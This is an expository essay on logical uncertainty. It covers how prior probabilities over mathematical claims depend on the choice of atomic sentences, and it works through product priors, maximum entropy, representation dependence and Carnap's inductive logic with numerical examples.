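# Prior probabilities for logical claims under limited reasoning, and how they depend on which sentences are taken as atomic

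## Sentences, atoms and degrees of belief for a reasoner with limited time

Logical uncertainty is doubt about a claim that logic or mathematics settles, held by someone who has not worked out the answer. The usual example is whether a far digit of pi, such as the 87,653rd decimal digit, is odd or even. A laptop can compute the digit in well under a second. Someone without a laptop still needs a probability to judge a bet on "odd", and most people would say one half. The ordinary rules of probability do not permit that answer. The study of logical uncertainty starts from this problem and draws on probability theory, mathematical logic and the theory of rational belief.

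*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes this kind of doubt from the ordinary kind using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, in which case she has to look at the coin. Or she may know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does, perhaps because it computes the parity of that digit of pi, which she can find by reasoning alone.

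Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, an essay on a mathematics blog, asks for digit number 10^100 of pi, which as far as he knows nobody has the computing resources to find. People still give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, so "odd" again has probability one half. They have no theorem to justify this, since nobody has proved that the digits of pi appear equally often in the long run, and in any case this is one particular digit, not a random draw.

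Such estimates need not be even splits. Yuan points out that before any test of divisibility, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N. For N near 10^100, this is roughly 1 in 230. A reasoner who then notices that N ends in an odd digit should about double her estimate, even though she has only thought longer about a number she already had.

A *bounded agent* is a reasoner with limited computing time, which at any moment has found only some of the logical relations among the claims it considers. Every actual reasoner is a bounded agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a reasoner without these limits, a video-game player called Alexei who can hold the whole game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what each series of button presses would do. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who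 is part of the world she reasons about and smaller than it, so she cannot store a full and accurate model of it, let alone work out everything such a model implies.

### Truth assignments and priors

An agent that wants probabilities for many claims at once can use propositional logic to organize them. An *atom*, or atomic sentence, is a sentence that a prior treats as having no internal structure. A *compound sentence* joins atoms with "not", "and", "or" and "if-then". A *truth assignment* makes each atom true or false, which determines the truth value of every compound sentence. For example, if A is true and B is false, then "A or B" is true and "if A, then B" is false. There are 2^n truth assignments for n atoms.

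A *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent starts with, before it has proved or calculated anything about the claims at hand. One way to specify a prior is to spread a total weight of 1 over the truth assignments. The probability of a sentence A, written P(A), is then the sum of the weights of the assignments that make A true.

The weights carry more information than the probabilities of the atoms. If A and B each have probability 1/2, the probability of "A and B" can be anywhere from 0, if the two sentences can't both be true, to 1/2, if they always have the same truth value. An agent can therefore assign probabilities to its atoms without determining the probabilities of its compounds.

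Whatever its weights, a prior of this form gives probability 1 to any sentence that is true in every truth assignment, such as "The digit is odd or the digit is not odd". Garrabrant and colleagues call an assignment of truth values to all sentences *propositionally consistent* if every compound sentence has the value determined by its connectives. Such an assignment has no contradictions that can be found from the connectives alone, without knowing what the atoms mean. An agent can check a finite list of sentences mechanically with a truth table. Assuming it can complete the check is a slight idealisation, because a table for 40 atoms has over a trillion rows, but the agent can tell when it has finished.

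### Why coherence demands too much

Probability theory asks for more than agreement with the connectives. A *coherent* prior obeys the probability laws with respect to all logical consequences, including those that depend on what the atoms mean and those that take a thousand pages to prove. Yuan puts the requirement in three axioms. A sentence that is trivially true has probability 1. Equivalent sentences have equal probability. And for any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). A short argument leads from these axioms to trouble:

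1. If A implies B, then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).
2. If T is a theorem, then 1+1=2 implies T, because T holds whatever one assumes.
3. So P(1+1=2) ≤ P(T), and T must be as certain as 1+1=2.

Coherence requires certainty of every logical truth, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*. The sentence "the 87,653rd digit is odd" must have probability 1 if the digit is odd, because it is then a theorem of arithmetic, and probability 0 if the digit is even. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

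Coherence allows doubt about some sentences, and a theorem that Yuan credits, with some hesitation, to the logician Haim Gaifman identifies exactly which ones. A model of a set of axioms is a mathematical structure in which they all hold. A prior that gives the axioms probability 1 is coherent if and only if its probabilities are those of drawing a model at random and checking which sentences are true in it. For Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute is true in some models and false in others. One such sentence is the statement that the axioms are consistent, so a coherent agent may be unsure of it and later change its mind. The digit of pi is the same in every model. Coherence therefore allows doubt about questions that no amount of calculation from the axioms would answer, but not about a question whose answer a laptop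 can compute at once, which is close to the reverse of what a bounded agent needs. Software would not help the agent, because no computer program can calculate a coherent prior over all of arithmetic.

The best-known defence of coherence is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. If an agent's probabilities are incoherent and it trades bets at the corresponding prices, a bookmaker can combine bets so that the agent is bound to lose. Suppose the agent will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if a particular digit of pi is odd. A bookmaker who has computed the digit knows whether to buy or sell the ticket, and is certain to profit. He needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, and Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, regard a standard that forbids such losses as implausibly strong. That seems right, because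 someone who bets on a coin toss against a person who has already seen the coin will also lose, and her loss shows that she was badly informed, not that her probability of one half was irrational.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who took up the problem in 1967, held that it is entirely general, because the theory requires people to act on the logical implications of everything they know. Hacking and, later, Daniel Garber proposed weaker norms for reasoners who cannot do that.

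An agent that assigns probability 1/2 to each parity of the digit goes wrong if it also keeps the law that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. An entry on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI alignment research, gives an example. Let Q be whichever of the claims "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" is false. In standard logic, a mathematically false statement like Q implies everything, including "I will win a billion dollars". If Q has probability 1/2, then winning the billion has probability at least 1/2, and the agent should be willing to pay 500 million dollars for a bet on the digit.

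This argument works as a criticism of mixing the two rules, but it does not describe reasoning that the agent could carry out. The agent gives 1/2 to "odd" and 1/2 to "even", and it gives nothing to "the digit has the parity that it does not have", which is an obvious contradiction. To reach the billion, it would have to know which of the two words is the false one, and once it knew that, it would no longer give each 1/2. A bounded agent can thus respect the implications it has found and avoid this kind of trouble, even though it cannot respect all implications.

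### What can serve as an atom in arithmetic

The discussion so far has not specified which sentences are atomic. In arithmetic the simplest candidates are equations without variables, such as 3+4=7, but a prior over these is of little use because an agent can check any of them by calculation, and the work grows only modestly with the length of the equation. An agent in a great hurry may still have some doubt. Garrabrant and colleagues write out a long row of ones joined by plus signs and ask whether the total is even, and the reader has to stop and count. But counting is more sensible than giving an equation like 3+4=8 some probability pending further evidence, and a prior over such equations alone would not cover any open question in mathematics.

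The open questions involve quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is", so the useful choice of atoms is every sentence whose main symbol is not a connective. Logicians call these prime sentences. They include simple equations and any sentence that begins with a quantifier, however complex. Garrabrant and colleagues, who adopt this choice, give an example that says, in words: if 1+1=2 and every x is greater than 0, then there is a y such that, for every z, if 7>1+1 then y+z>2. This sentence has three atoms. The first is 1+1=2. The second is "there is an x that is not greater than 0", because they read "every x is" as "there is no x that is not" and the outer "not" counts as a connective. The third is everything from "there is a y" to the end. The inequality 7>1+1 would be an atom if it stood alone, but here it is inside the third atom, which propositional logic treats as a single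 unit.

(Whether one takes "every n has F" or "some n lacks F" as the atom makes no difference to what follows, since each is the negation of the other. The first is easier to read.)

The claim about pi is a quantified sentence. The basic language of arithmetic has no symbol for the nth digit of pi, so the claim has to describe a computation, roughly in the form "every number that this program outputs on input 87,653 is odd". Anyone can write that sentence without running the program. The prior treats the whole sentence as an atom and assigns it a probability without using its internal structure.

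If a prior treats sentences that start with a quantifier as atoms, it can miss relations between them that depend on their contents. Let F be the property that a number n has when 2n+4 is the sum of two primes. Then "every n has F" is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. "3 has F" means that 10 is the sum of two primes, which is true because 10=3+7. Both sentences start with a quantifier when written out, so both are atoms, and two atoms have four truth assignments.

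| "Every n has F" | "3 has F" | Contradiction visible from the connectives? | Possible in arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | yes, if the conjecture holds |
| true | false | no | no, the first sentence implies the second |
| false | true | no | yes, if the conjecture fails |
| false | false | no | no, since 10=3+7 |

An agent could assign probability 0.9 to Goldbach's conjecture and 0.5 to the single case of 10, and checking with a truth table would not detect the error. Inferring a single case from a universal claim is one of the most elementary steps in logic, but it relies on a law about quantifiers, and truth tables cover only connectives. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that learns from a procedure that outputs more and more theorems over time. They note that this procedure therefore has to supply the laws of quantifiers along with the theorems of arithmetic.

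The digits of pi raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the atoms are the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", all about the same digit, there are 1,024 truth assignments. The digit has exactly one value in only 10 of them.

Neighbouring fields use the word "atom" differently. In Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", an atom is a complete description of a case. Two unrelated sentences A and B yield four atoms, "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither", which correspond to the truth assignments above. A and B themselves are called generators. In inductive logic, which studies how observed cases bear on unobserved ones, an atom is a complete description of a single object in terms of the available predicates, for example "black and not a raven". A reader who moves between these literatures can easily confuse the 2^n complete descriptions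 with the n sentences or predicates they are built from.

A prior built on atoms needs a rule for assigning probabilities to compounds, since the probabilities of the atoms do not determine them. The most common rule is to treat the atoms as independent. The results may also depend on which sentences are chosen as atoms. "The digit is odd" can be a single atom or the compound "the digit is 1 or 3 or 5 or 7 or 9", and the definitions do not guarantee that it gets the same probability both ways. Atoms can also be logically related, as when Goldbach's conjecture implies that 10 is the sum of two primes. A bounded agent knows only some of these relations, and it needs a policy for both the known and the undiscovered ones.

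## Independent atoms, and what happens when different atoms are chosen

Treating the atoms as independent means that learning the truth values of some of them leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. The result is a *product prior*, and building one takes three steps:

1. Choose a probability for each atom, say a for A and b for B.
2. Give each truth assignment a weight by multiplying one number per atom: the atom's probability if the assignment makes it true, and 1 minus that probability if the assignment makes it false.
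3. Get the probability of each compound by adding weights, as with any other prior over truth assignments.

Suppose A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.3.

| A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| true | false | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| false | true | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| false | false | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |

"A and B" is true in one assignment, so P(A and B) = ab = 0.18. "A or B" is false only when both atoms are false, so P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab = 0.72.

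For n atoms with probabilities p1 to pn, the weight of an assignment is x1 × x2 × ... × xn, where xi is pi if the assignment makes the ith atom true and 1 − pi otherwise. The weights add up to 1 because they are the terms in the expansion of (p1 + (1 − p1)) × ... × (pn + (1 − pn)), and each factor equals 1.

The appeal for a bounded agent is obvious. A product prior over 40 atoms needs only 40 numbers, where an unrestricted one needs a weight for every row of the truth table. A compound that mentions only three of the atoms takes eight assignments to evaluate, because the other 37 atoms drop out of the sum. (A compound that mentions all 40 can still be very slow to evaluate.)

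If each of the n atoms has probability 1/2, the product prior is fair. Each of the 2^n assignments then has weight 1/2^n, and the probability of a compound is the proportion of assignments that make it true, so "A and B" has probability 1/4 and "A or B" has probability 3/4.

### Two routes to the fair prior

One argument for the fair prior uses the principle of indifference, the rule that alternatives deserve equal probability when there is no known reason to prefer any of them. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, traces the name to John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Applied to the truth assignments, the principle gives each one probability 1/2^n, which is the fair product prior. Independence follows without being assumed, because half the assignments make A true, half make B true, and a quarter make both true.

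The argument depends on applying indifference to truth assignments rather than to some other set of alternatives. Norton imagines two coins on display. Counting by the number of heads gives three alternatives with probability 1/3 each, while counting by what each coin shows gives four with probability 1/4 each. The second count is familiar from probability exercises, which stipulate fair and independent tosses. Here nobody has said how the coins got there, and Norton remarks that a collector would very likely show one of each side. Giving the four arrangements equal weight is therefore a guess about the coins, which lack of information alone does not justify.

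The other argument uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prior spreads its weight. The entropy of weights w1, w2, ... is −(w1 ln w1 + w2 ln w2 + ...). It is 0 when one assignment has all the weight. With four assignments, it is highest when each has weight 1/4, which gives ln 4, or about 1.39. Under the principle of maximum entropy, an agent chooses the prior with the highest entropy among those that agree with what it knows. An agent that knows nothing gets the fair prior again.

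Maximum entropy also leads to unfair product priors. Suppose the agent knows that P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.3 and nothing else. Many priors satisfy both conditions. One, with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, allows B to be true only when A is, and has an entropy of about 1.09. The weights in the table above have an entropy of about 1.28, the highest the two conditions allow. So maximum entropy yields independence whenever the agent has a probability for each atom and no information that connects them.

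The reasoning behind the principle is that the agent should add as little information as possible to what it has. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, doubts that this is the only sensible aim. If an agent that maximises entropy is told that a biased coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, it picks 0.6, the value nearest to 0.5. Jaeger finds 0.75 more intuitive, since the range probably came from someone who tossed the coin, observed a frequency near the middle and allowed a margin on both sides. Averaging over all the probabilities in the range gives 0.75. But averaging has the defect that adding the sentence "the coin is a quarter" to the language changes the answer for heads, even though the agent has no information about quarters.

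Maximum entropy does not have this defect. Adding an unrelated atom leaves all the old probabilities unchanged. But the choice of vocabulary still affects the probabilities it assigns.

### One claim, as an atom and as a compound

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller consider how likely an object is to be colorful when an agent knows nothing about it. If "colorful" is the only atom, there are two equally likely truth assignments, so the answer is 1/2. If the atoms are instead "red", "blue" and "green", and "colorful" means "red or blue or green", there are eight equally likely assignments. Only one makes all three atoms false, so the answer is now 7/8, even though the agent has learned nothing about the object.

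The assignments in which the object is both red and blue explain only part of the gap. In a later variant, Halpern and Koller let the object be in exactly one of four states, red, blue, green or colorless. Equal weights for these give "colorful" a probability of 3/4, which is lower than 7/8 but still well above 1/2. Jaeger gives an example in which both alternatives can be true, since Mars could have both plant and animal life. The claim that there is life on Mars gets 1/2 as a single atom, but 3/4 when written as "there is plant life on Mars or there is animal life on Mars".

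A claim written as an "or" of k fair atoms has probability 1 − 1/2^k, and one written as an "and" of k fair atoms has probability 1/2^k. An agent can therefore push a claim's probability towards 1 or 0 just by choosing how many atoms to split it into.

The probabilities of mathematical claims also depend on the choice of atoms. "The digit is odd" has probability 1/2 as an atom. If the atoms are instead the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", "odd" is an "or" of five of them and has probability 31/32, as does "even". Because the atoms are independent, the probability that the digit is both odd and even is (31/32)², or about 0.94. The agent can easily fix this because it knows that a digit has only one value and that five of the ten values are odd.

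Goldbach's conjecture is a harder case. It is equivalent to the conjunction of two claims: that every multiple of 4 is the sum of two primes, and that every other even number from 6 upwards (6, 10, 14 and so on) is too. If the conjecture is a single atom, it has probability 1/2. If the two claims are the atoms, it has probability 1/4. Sorting the even numbers into ten classes by their remainder when divided by 20 gives ten atoms and a probability of 1/1,024. The same rule produces all three probabilities, and an agent that knows no connection between the classes has no relation to appeal to, whereas it had one in the digit example.

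Intuitively, 1/1,024 seems wrong. If Goldbach's conjecture holds for nine of the classes, most people would be more confident about the tenth, because they would suspect a common reason. Independence rules out this increase in confidence. Treating the whole conjecture as one atom hides the problem, because the prior then cannot describe a case in which some classes conform and others do not.

### Half of the birds fly

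The choice of atoms can cause trouble even when no longer formula replaces an atom, as one did in the colorful objects example. Halpern and Koller have another example in which the number of atoms stays the same. An agent knows that half of the birds fly and wants the probability that some object is a bird. It could take "bird" and "fly" as atoms, or it could take "bird" and "flying-bird" and add that every flying-bird is a bird.

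If the atoms are "bird" and "fly", there are four possible cases. Equal weights satisfy the condition that half of the birds fly, so entropy is highest when each case has probability 1/4, and P(bird) = 1/2. If the atoms are "bird" and "flying-bird", there are also four truth assignments, but the agent has excluded the one in which "flying-bird" is true and "bird" is false. The other three get 1/3 each, so half of the birds still fly, but P(bird) = 2/3.

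| Kind of object | Atoms "bird" and "fly" | Atoms "bird" and "flying-bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird that flies | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Bird that does not fly | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Non-bird that flies | 1/4 | one case with the next row, 1/3 in all |
| Non-bird that does not fly | 1/4 | see the row above |

An agent with "flying-bird" instead of "fly" in its vocabulary cannot distinguish a bat from a cat. Both are non-birds and share one case, while birds still have two. This alone lowers the weight of non-birds from 1/2 to 1/3. Halpern and Koller think "bird" and "fly" may be the more natural pair, but they regard both vocabularies as adequate ways to record what the agent was told. This seems right, because the information concerned birds and both vocabularies capture it fully.

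The atoms "bird" and "flying-bird" are also no longer independent, because they are logically related. Their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, whose product is 2/9, but the probability that both are true is 1/3.

### Recodings that leave the fair prior alone

A *recoding* describes the same possibilities with a different set of atoms, and some recodings lose no information. For example, we can replace the atoms p and q with p and r, where r says that p and q have the same truth value. We can still recover q, because it is true exactly when p and r have the same truth value.

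| p | q | r | Fair weight | Weight if P(p) = P(q) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| true | false | false | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| false | true | false | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| false | false | true | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Each assignment of truth values to p and q corresponds to exactly one assignment to p and r, so the recoding only relabels the same four cases. A fair prior gives all four cases equal probability, however they are labeled. An agent that starts with p and r as fair, independent atoms therefore arrives at the same probabilities for everything as one that starts with p and q.

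Some recodings that increase the number of cases are harmless too. Halpern and Koller show why by splitting maximum entropy into two stages. The method starts with equal weights, then changes them as little as possible, measured by relative entropy, to fit the information. If the information just excludes some cases, this is ordinary conditioning, which drops those cases and scales up the rest. Halpern and Koller prove that if two descriptions agree before any information is added, they still agree afterwards. Whether a recoding is harmless therefore depends only on whether the equal starting weights agree, and they do when every old case splits into the same number of new ones.

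Adding an unrelated atom passes this test because it splits each case in two. Replacing an atom A with "exactly one of A1 and A2 is true" also passes, since that sentence is true in two of the four new assignments and false in the other two. Replacing A with "A1 or A2" fails, because the case where A is true becomes three cases while the case where A is false stays single. For "colorful", the split is seven cases where it is true to one where it is false. Merging cases unevenly also fails, as when the two kinds of non-bird become one and the two kinds of bird remain separate.

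So the fair prior stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the truth assignments, and under a refinement that splits each of them into the same number of new ones. It changes when some assignments are split or merged more than others.

### Biased priors are more fragile

Relabelling leaves the fair prior unchanged only because its weights are all equal. Let p and q be two unproved conjectures, and suppose the agent gives each a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent. The last column of the table shows the resulting weights. The sentence r, that the conjectures are both true or both false, has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. "p and r" holds only when both conjectures are true, so P(p and r) = 0.64, whereas it would be 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544 if p and r were independent.

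The probabilities of p and r are dependent. Learning that p is true should raise the probability of r from 0.68 to 0.8, because q is probably true as well, and learning that p is false should lower it to 0.2. An agent that took p and r as its atoms, gave them the correct probabilities of 0.8 and 0.68, and then assumed independence would get several other probabilities wrong. For example, it would give q a probability of 0.544 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608, while an agent that started from q would give it 0.8.

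If P(p) = a and P(q) = b, then P(r) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) and P(p and r) = ab. For p and r to be independent, ab must equal a × P(r), which simplifies to b = 1/2 unless a is 0 or 1. The recoding therefore preserves independence when q is fair, however biased p may be, and otherwise only when the agent is already certain about p. Swapping the names of atoms or replacing an atom with its negation always preserves independence, but most other relabellings can break it.

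This matters because people rarely want to keep a fair prior for long. A mathematician with some feel for the subject will assign one conjecture a probability of 0.8 and another 0.1. Once she does, the prior she gets by treating the basic claims as independent depends on which claims she takes as basic, even among vocabularies that distinguish exactly the same cases.

Halpern and Koller partly solve this problem by working with the whole set of product priors instead of picking one. Suppose an object's colour is one group of alternatives and its species another. The agent can then replace "colorful" with "red, blue or green", leave the species words alone, and keep the conclusion that colour and species are independent. It can also list the groups in a different order. But it cannot define a new atom that mixes colour with species, as r mixes p with q. The drawback is that the agent has no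 definite probability for "colorful" until it learns more. Halpern and Koller also prove that no method that assumes independence by default gives the same answers under every legitimate recoding.

### How typical are the bad cases?

A defender of the fair prior might reply that these examples are contrived, and a counting argument in Norton's *What Logics of Induction are There?* gives this reply some support. Each subset of N mutually exclusive cases, which here can be truth assignments, corresponds to the claim that the truth lies in that subset. When N is large, nearly all of these claims cover close to half of the cases. With N = 10,000, about 99.7 per cent of them cover between 48.5 and 51.5 per cent. Two claims picked at random will usually share about a quarter of the cases, as independence requires when each covers about half.

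Under a fair prior, two compounds chosen at random are almost always nearly independent, and their probabilities are close to 1/2. An agent that chose new atoms at random from all possible compounds would therefore usually get another nearly fair prior.

Norton's result is correct, but nobody picks atoms that way, and the result describes sentences that hardly anyone will ever write down. With 14 atoms there are over 16,000 truth assignments, and a typical subset of them has no description much shorter than a list. The sentences people care about are short, and short disjunctions and conjunctions differ greatly from random subsets. "Plant life or animal life" is true in three quarters of the cases, and Goldbach's conjecture, written as a conjunction of ten atoms, is true in about a thousandth.

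### Can the choice of atoms be evidence?

Some have concluded that probabilities should depend on the choice of atoms. The logician Jeff Paris formulated a principle of atomicity, under which replacing an atom with a formula in new vocabulary should leave the inferred probabilities unchanged. He showed that no method that always selects a single prior can satisfy it. According to Jaeger, Paris and his colleague Alena Vencovská later argued that the principle was unreasonable because whether someone writes A or "A1 or A2" is itself relevant information and may properly influence the answer.

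A biologist may have separate words for plant and animal life on Mars because she sees two separate ways for life to arise there. Halpern and Koller accept that a choice of vocabulary can encode its author's view of the world, but they do not think it always does. They describe two agents with different sensors, and so different vocabularies, that have not yet observed anything. Both can talk about the distance to a tree. It would be odd if they disagreed about that distance merely because their sensors differ, and odder still if they changed their minds after swapping sensors they had not yet used.

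Halpern and Koller conclude that a method should give the same answers under all *reasonable* representations of a problem, but need not do so under others. This works as long as the reasonable representations agree. Norton gives an example in which they don't. Someone has chosen one square on a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Indifference among the five rows gives the single squares at the top and bottom probability 1/5 each. Both are in the middle column, so that column must have probability at least 2/5. But indifference among the five columns gives it 1/5. The board looks the same when turned 90 degrees, so there is no reason to prefer rows to columns.

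Norton's own response is to stop representing complete ignorance as a probability. He gives the same degree of support to every contingent claim, that is, every claim that deductive logic does not settle. "Exactly one head" gets as much support as "heads, then tails", even though it also covers "tails, then heads". Breaking a claim into parts therefore does not change its support, so the problem of "colorful" disappears.

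This is a serious drawback, because an agent in that state cannot even rank a claim above one of its own parts. The scheme also applies poorly to mathematics. Deductive logic settles whether a given digit of pi is odd, so the claim that it is odd is not contingent in Norton's sense, and an agent that has not done the calculation cannot tell whether the claim is a theorem or a contradiction. The agent could treat as contingent any claim that the logical connectives alone do not settle, but which claims those are depends on which sentences it takes as atoms.

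## Learning from instances, and the effect of adding a predicate

Product priors also prevent an agent from learning by experience. Suppose the atoms are "object 1 is red", "object 2 is red" and so on, each with probability 1/2, and the first three objects turn out to be red. The prior probability was 1/8 that the first three would all be red and 1/16 that the first four would be, so the probability that the fourth is red is now (1/16)/(1/8) = 1/2, the same as before. It would still be 1/2 for the next object after a million red ones. If each atom instead has probability a, the same calculation gives a^4/a^3 = a, so the observations still make no difference. The same problem arose with the ten classes of even numbers in the Goldbach example.

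The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on this problem for much of the last thirty years of his life. Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, starts from a language that has names for objects, and predicates for their properties (such as "red") and the relations between them. A *state description* settles every atomic sentence in the language as true or false, so it is the same as a truth assignment. Carnap points out that the laws of probability alone don't determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, except in special cases where the support is 0 or 1.

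He asked that inductive logic treat all individuals alike, rather than fill the gap with an unrestricted principle of indifference, which he thought led to contradictions. This requirement is called *exchangeability*, and it means that permuting the names of the objects leaves every probability unchanged. The fair prior satisfies it, so exchangeability alone does not produce learning.

### Equal weight for each structure

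A *structure description* records how many objects there are of each kind but not which objects they are. *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism* (2010) explains how to get one from a state description by replacing each name with a variable and putting "there is" in front for each variable. With "red" as the only predicate, four objects have 16 state descriptions but only five structure descriptions, one for each possible number of red objects.

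According to *Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability* (2024), the measure Carnap favoured in 1950 gives every structure description the same weight and then divides that weight equally among its state descriptions.

| Red objects out of four | State descriptions | Weight of each, fair prior | Weight of each, Carnap's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
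| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

The first three objects are red in two state descriptions, one where the fourth is also red (weight 1/5) and one where it is not (weight 1/20). Their total weight is 1/4, so if the first three objects are red, the fourth is red with probability (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5.

The same reasoning works for any number of kinds. Let there be K kinds and n objects, with n1 of the first kind, n2 of the second and so on.

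1. There are (n + K − 1)! / (n! (K − 1)!) structure descriptions, all with equal weight.
2. The structure description with these counts covers n! / (n1! n2! ... nK!) state descriptions.
3. Each of those therefore has weight n1! n2! ... nK! (K − 1)! / (n + K − 1)!.
4. One more object of kind i multiplies this weight by (ni + 1)/(n + K), which is the probability that the next object is of kind i.

With two kinds the formula is (n1 + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession.

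Bruno de Finetti proved that if an infinite sequence of yes-or-no observations is exchangeable, its probabilities are those of repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, averaged over some distribution for the bias. An agent learns from the observations by updating that distribution. Carnap's measure for one predicate amounts to spreading the distribution evenly from 0 to 1, because averaging p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) over all values of p gives k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, the weight in step 3. The fair prior amounts to certainty that the bias is 1/2, so an agent with that prior learns nothing from the tosses.

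### A predicate that should not matter

Adding the predicate "round" to the language gives four kinds of object, two of which are red. After three red objects, the probability that the next is red is the sum of the probabilities of the two red kinds. Their counts add up to 3, so the sum is (3 + 2)/(3 + 4) = 5/7. This result doesn't depend on the shapes of the three objects, so the agent need not know them. Adding the predicate alone lowers the agent's confidence that the next object is red from 4/5 to 5/7.

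The cause is uneven splitting, as in the "colorful" example. Two objects described only by colour have three structure descriptions (both red, one red, neither red), each with weight 1/3. Adding "round" to the language gives ten equally weighted structure descriptions. Both objects are red in three of them, one is red in four, and neither is red in three, so the original cases now have weights 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10. This shifts weight from uniform pairs to mixed ones, and an agent that expects more mixture generalises more cautiously.

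Adding more predicates weakens learning further. With q predicates there are 2^q kinds, half of them red, and the probability that the next object is red after three red ones is (3 + 2^(q − 1))/(3 + 2^q). With ten predicates this is barely above 1/2, almost the same as under the product prior.

### A fixed learning parameter

Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, gives the general formula behind Carnap's systems. The probability that the next object is of kind i is (ni + αi)/(n + α1 + ... + αK), where each α is a starting weight for one kind. The 1950 measure sets every α to 1, so their total is K and doubles with each new predicate. Carnap later introduced a parameter, λ, for the total, which he divided equally among the kinds:

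probability that the next object is of kind i = (ni + λ/K)/(n + λ)

One can think of λ as the number of imaginary objects the agent counts along with the real ones. Holding λ fixed while K grows removes the effect of the extra predicate. Half of the kinds are red whatever the other predicates are, so the starting weights of the red kinds always add up to λ/2. Their observed counts always add up to the number of red objects. With λ = 2, after three red objects, the probability that the next one is red is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5 in every language.

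| Predicates | Kinds | Next is red, equal structure weights | Next is red, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5/7 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7/11 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 515/1,027 | 4/5 |

A large λ makes the agent slow to learn, and as λ goes to infinity the formula approaches the fair product prior. At λ = 0, a single red object makes the agent certain that all the others are red. The formula does not determine which value of λ to use.

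A fixed λ can also give too much weight to a single observation when the vocabulary is rich. With ten predicates and λ = 2, an agent that has seen one object assigns a probability of about 1/3 to the next one matching it in all ten respects. Under the 1950 measure, the probability is 2/1,025. A value of 1/3 may be reasonable for birds, since two ravens share many traits, but it is far too high for ten unrelated facts about two strangers.

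Neither version lets an agent generalise from one kind to a similar kind. Huttegger traces this to the logician W. E. Johnson's postulate that the probability of a kind depends only on its own count and the total number of observations. Suppose that all three red objects seen so far were round, and the agent learns that the next object is not round. The two non-round kinds both have a count of 0, so the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the object being red, as if it had seen nothing.

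Carnap considered a repair, which Maher developed further. It averages Carnap's system for the four kinds with a prior that learns about colour and shape separately. If both start with weight 1/2, and every α is 1, the non-round object is red with probability 0.64, which is at least a change in the right direction. But Huttegger doubts the rationale, because he finds no straightforward link between treating colour and shape as independent and regarding a red ball as similar to a red cube.

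### Which priors extend to larger languages

Kließ and Paris (2018), in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, study the general requirement that a prior should survive when its language is enlarged. Pure inductive logic examines priors over sentences whose predicates have no particular meaning. The paper combines two conditions on priors that are already exchangeable in their objects.

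*Predicate exchangeability* requires that permuting the predicates leave every probability unchanged. For example, "object 1 is red and not round" must be as probable as "object 1 is round and not red".

A prior over predicates that apply to single objects is *language invariant* if it belongs to a family with one prior for each finite set of predicates. Every prior in the family must satisfy predicate exchangeability, and when one language contains another, their priors must agree on every sentence of the smaller one. The priors with a given λ form such a family. Each of Carnap's 1950 priors is therefore language invariant on its own. For example, the prior for two predicates has λ = 4, and it can be extended to any larger language by keeping λ at 4. But Carnap's rule for choosing a prior in each language switches to a different family whenever the vocabulary grows, so the priors it chooses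 do not together form a language-invariant family.

Some priors satisfy predicate exchangeability but cannot be extended to a new predicate while still satisfying it. Suppose an agent treats "red" and "round" alike and is certain that every object is one or the other but not both. If it adds "heavy" and treats all three predicates alike, it must be certain that every object satisfies exactly one predicate from each pair. This is impossible, because at least two of the three predicates must have the same truth value for any given object.

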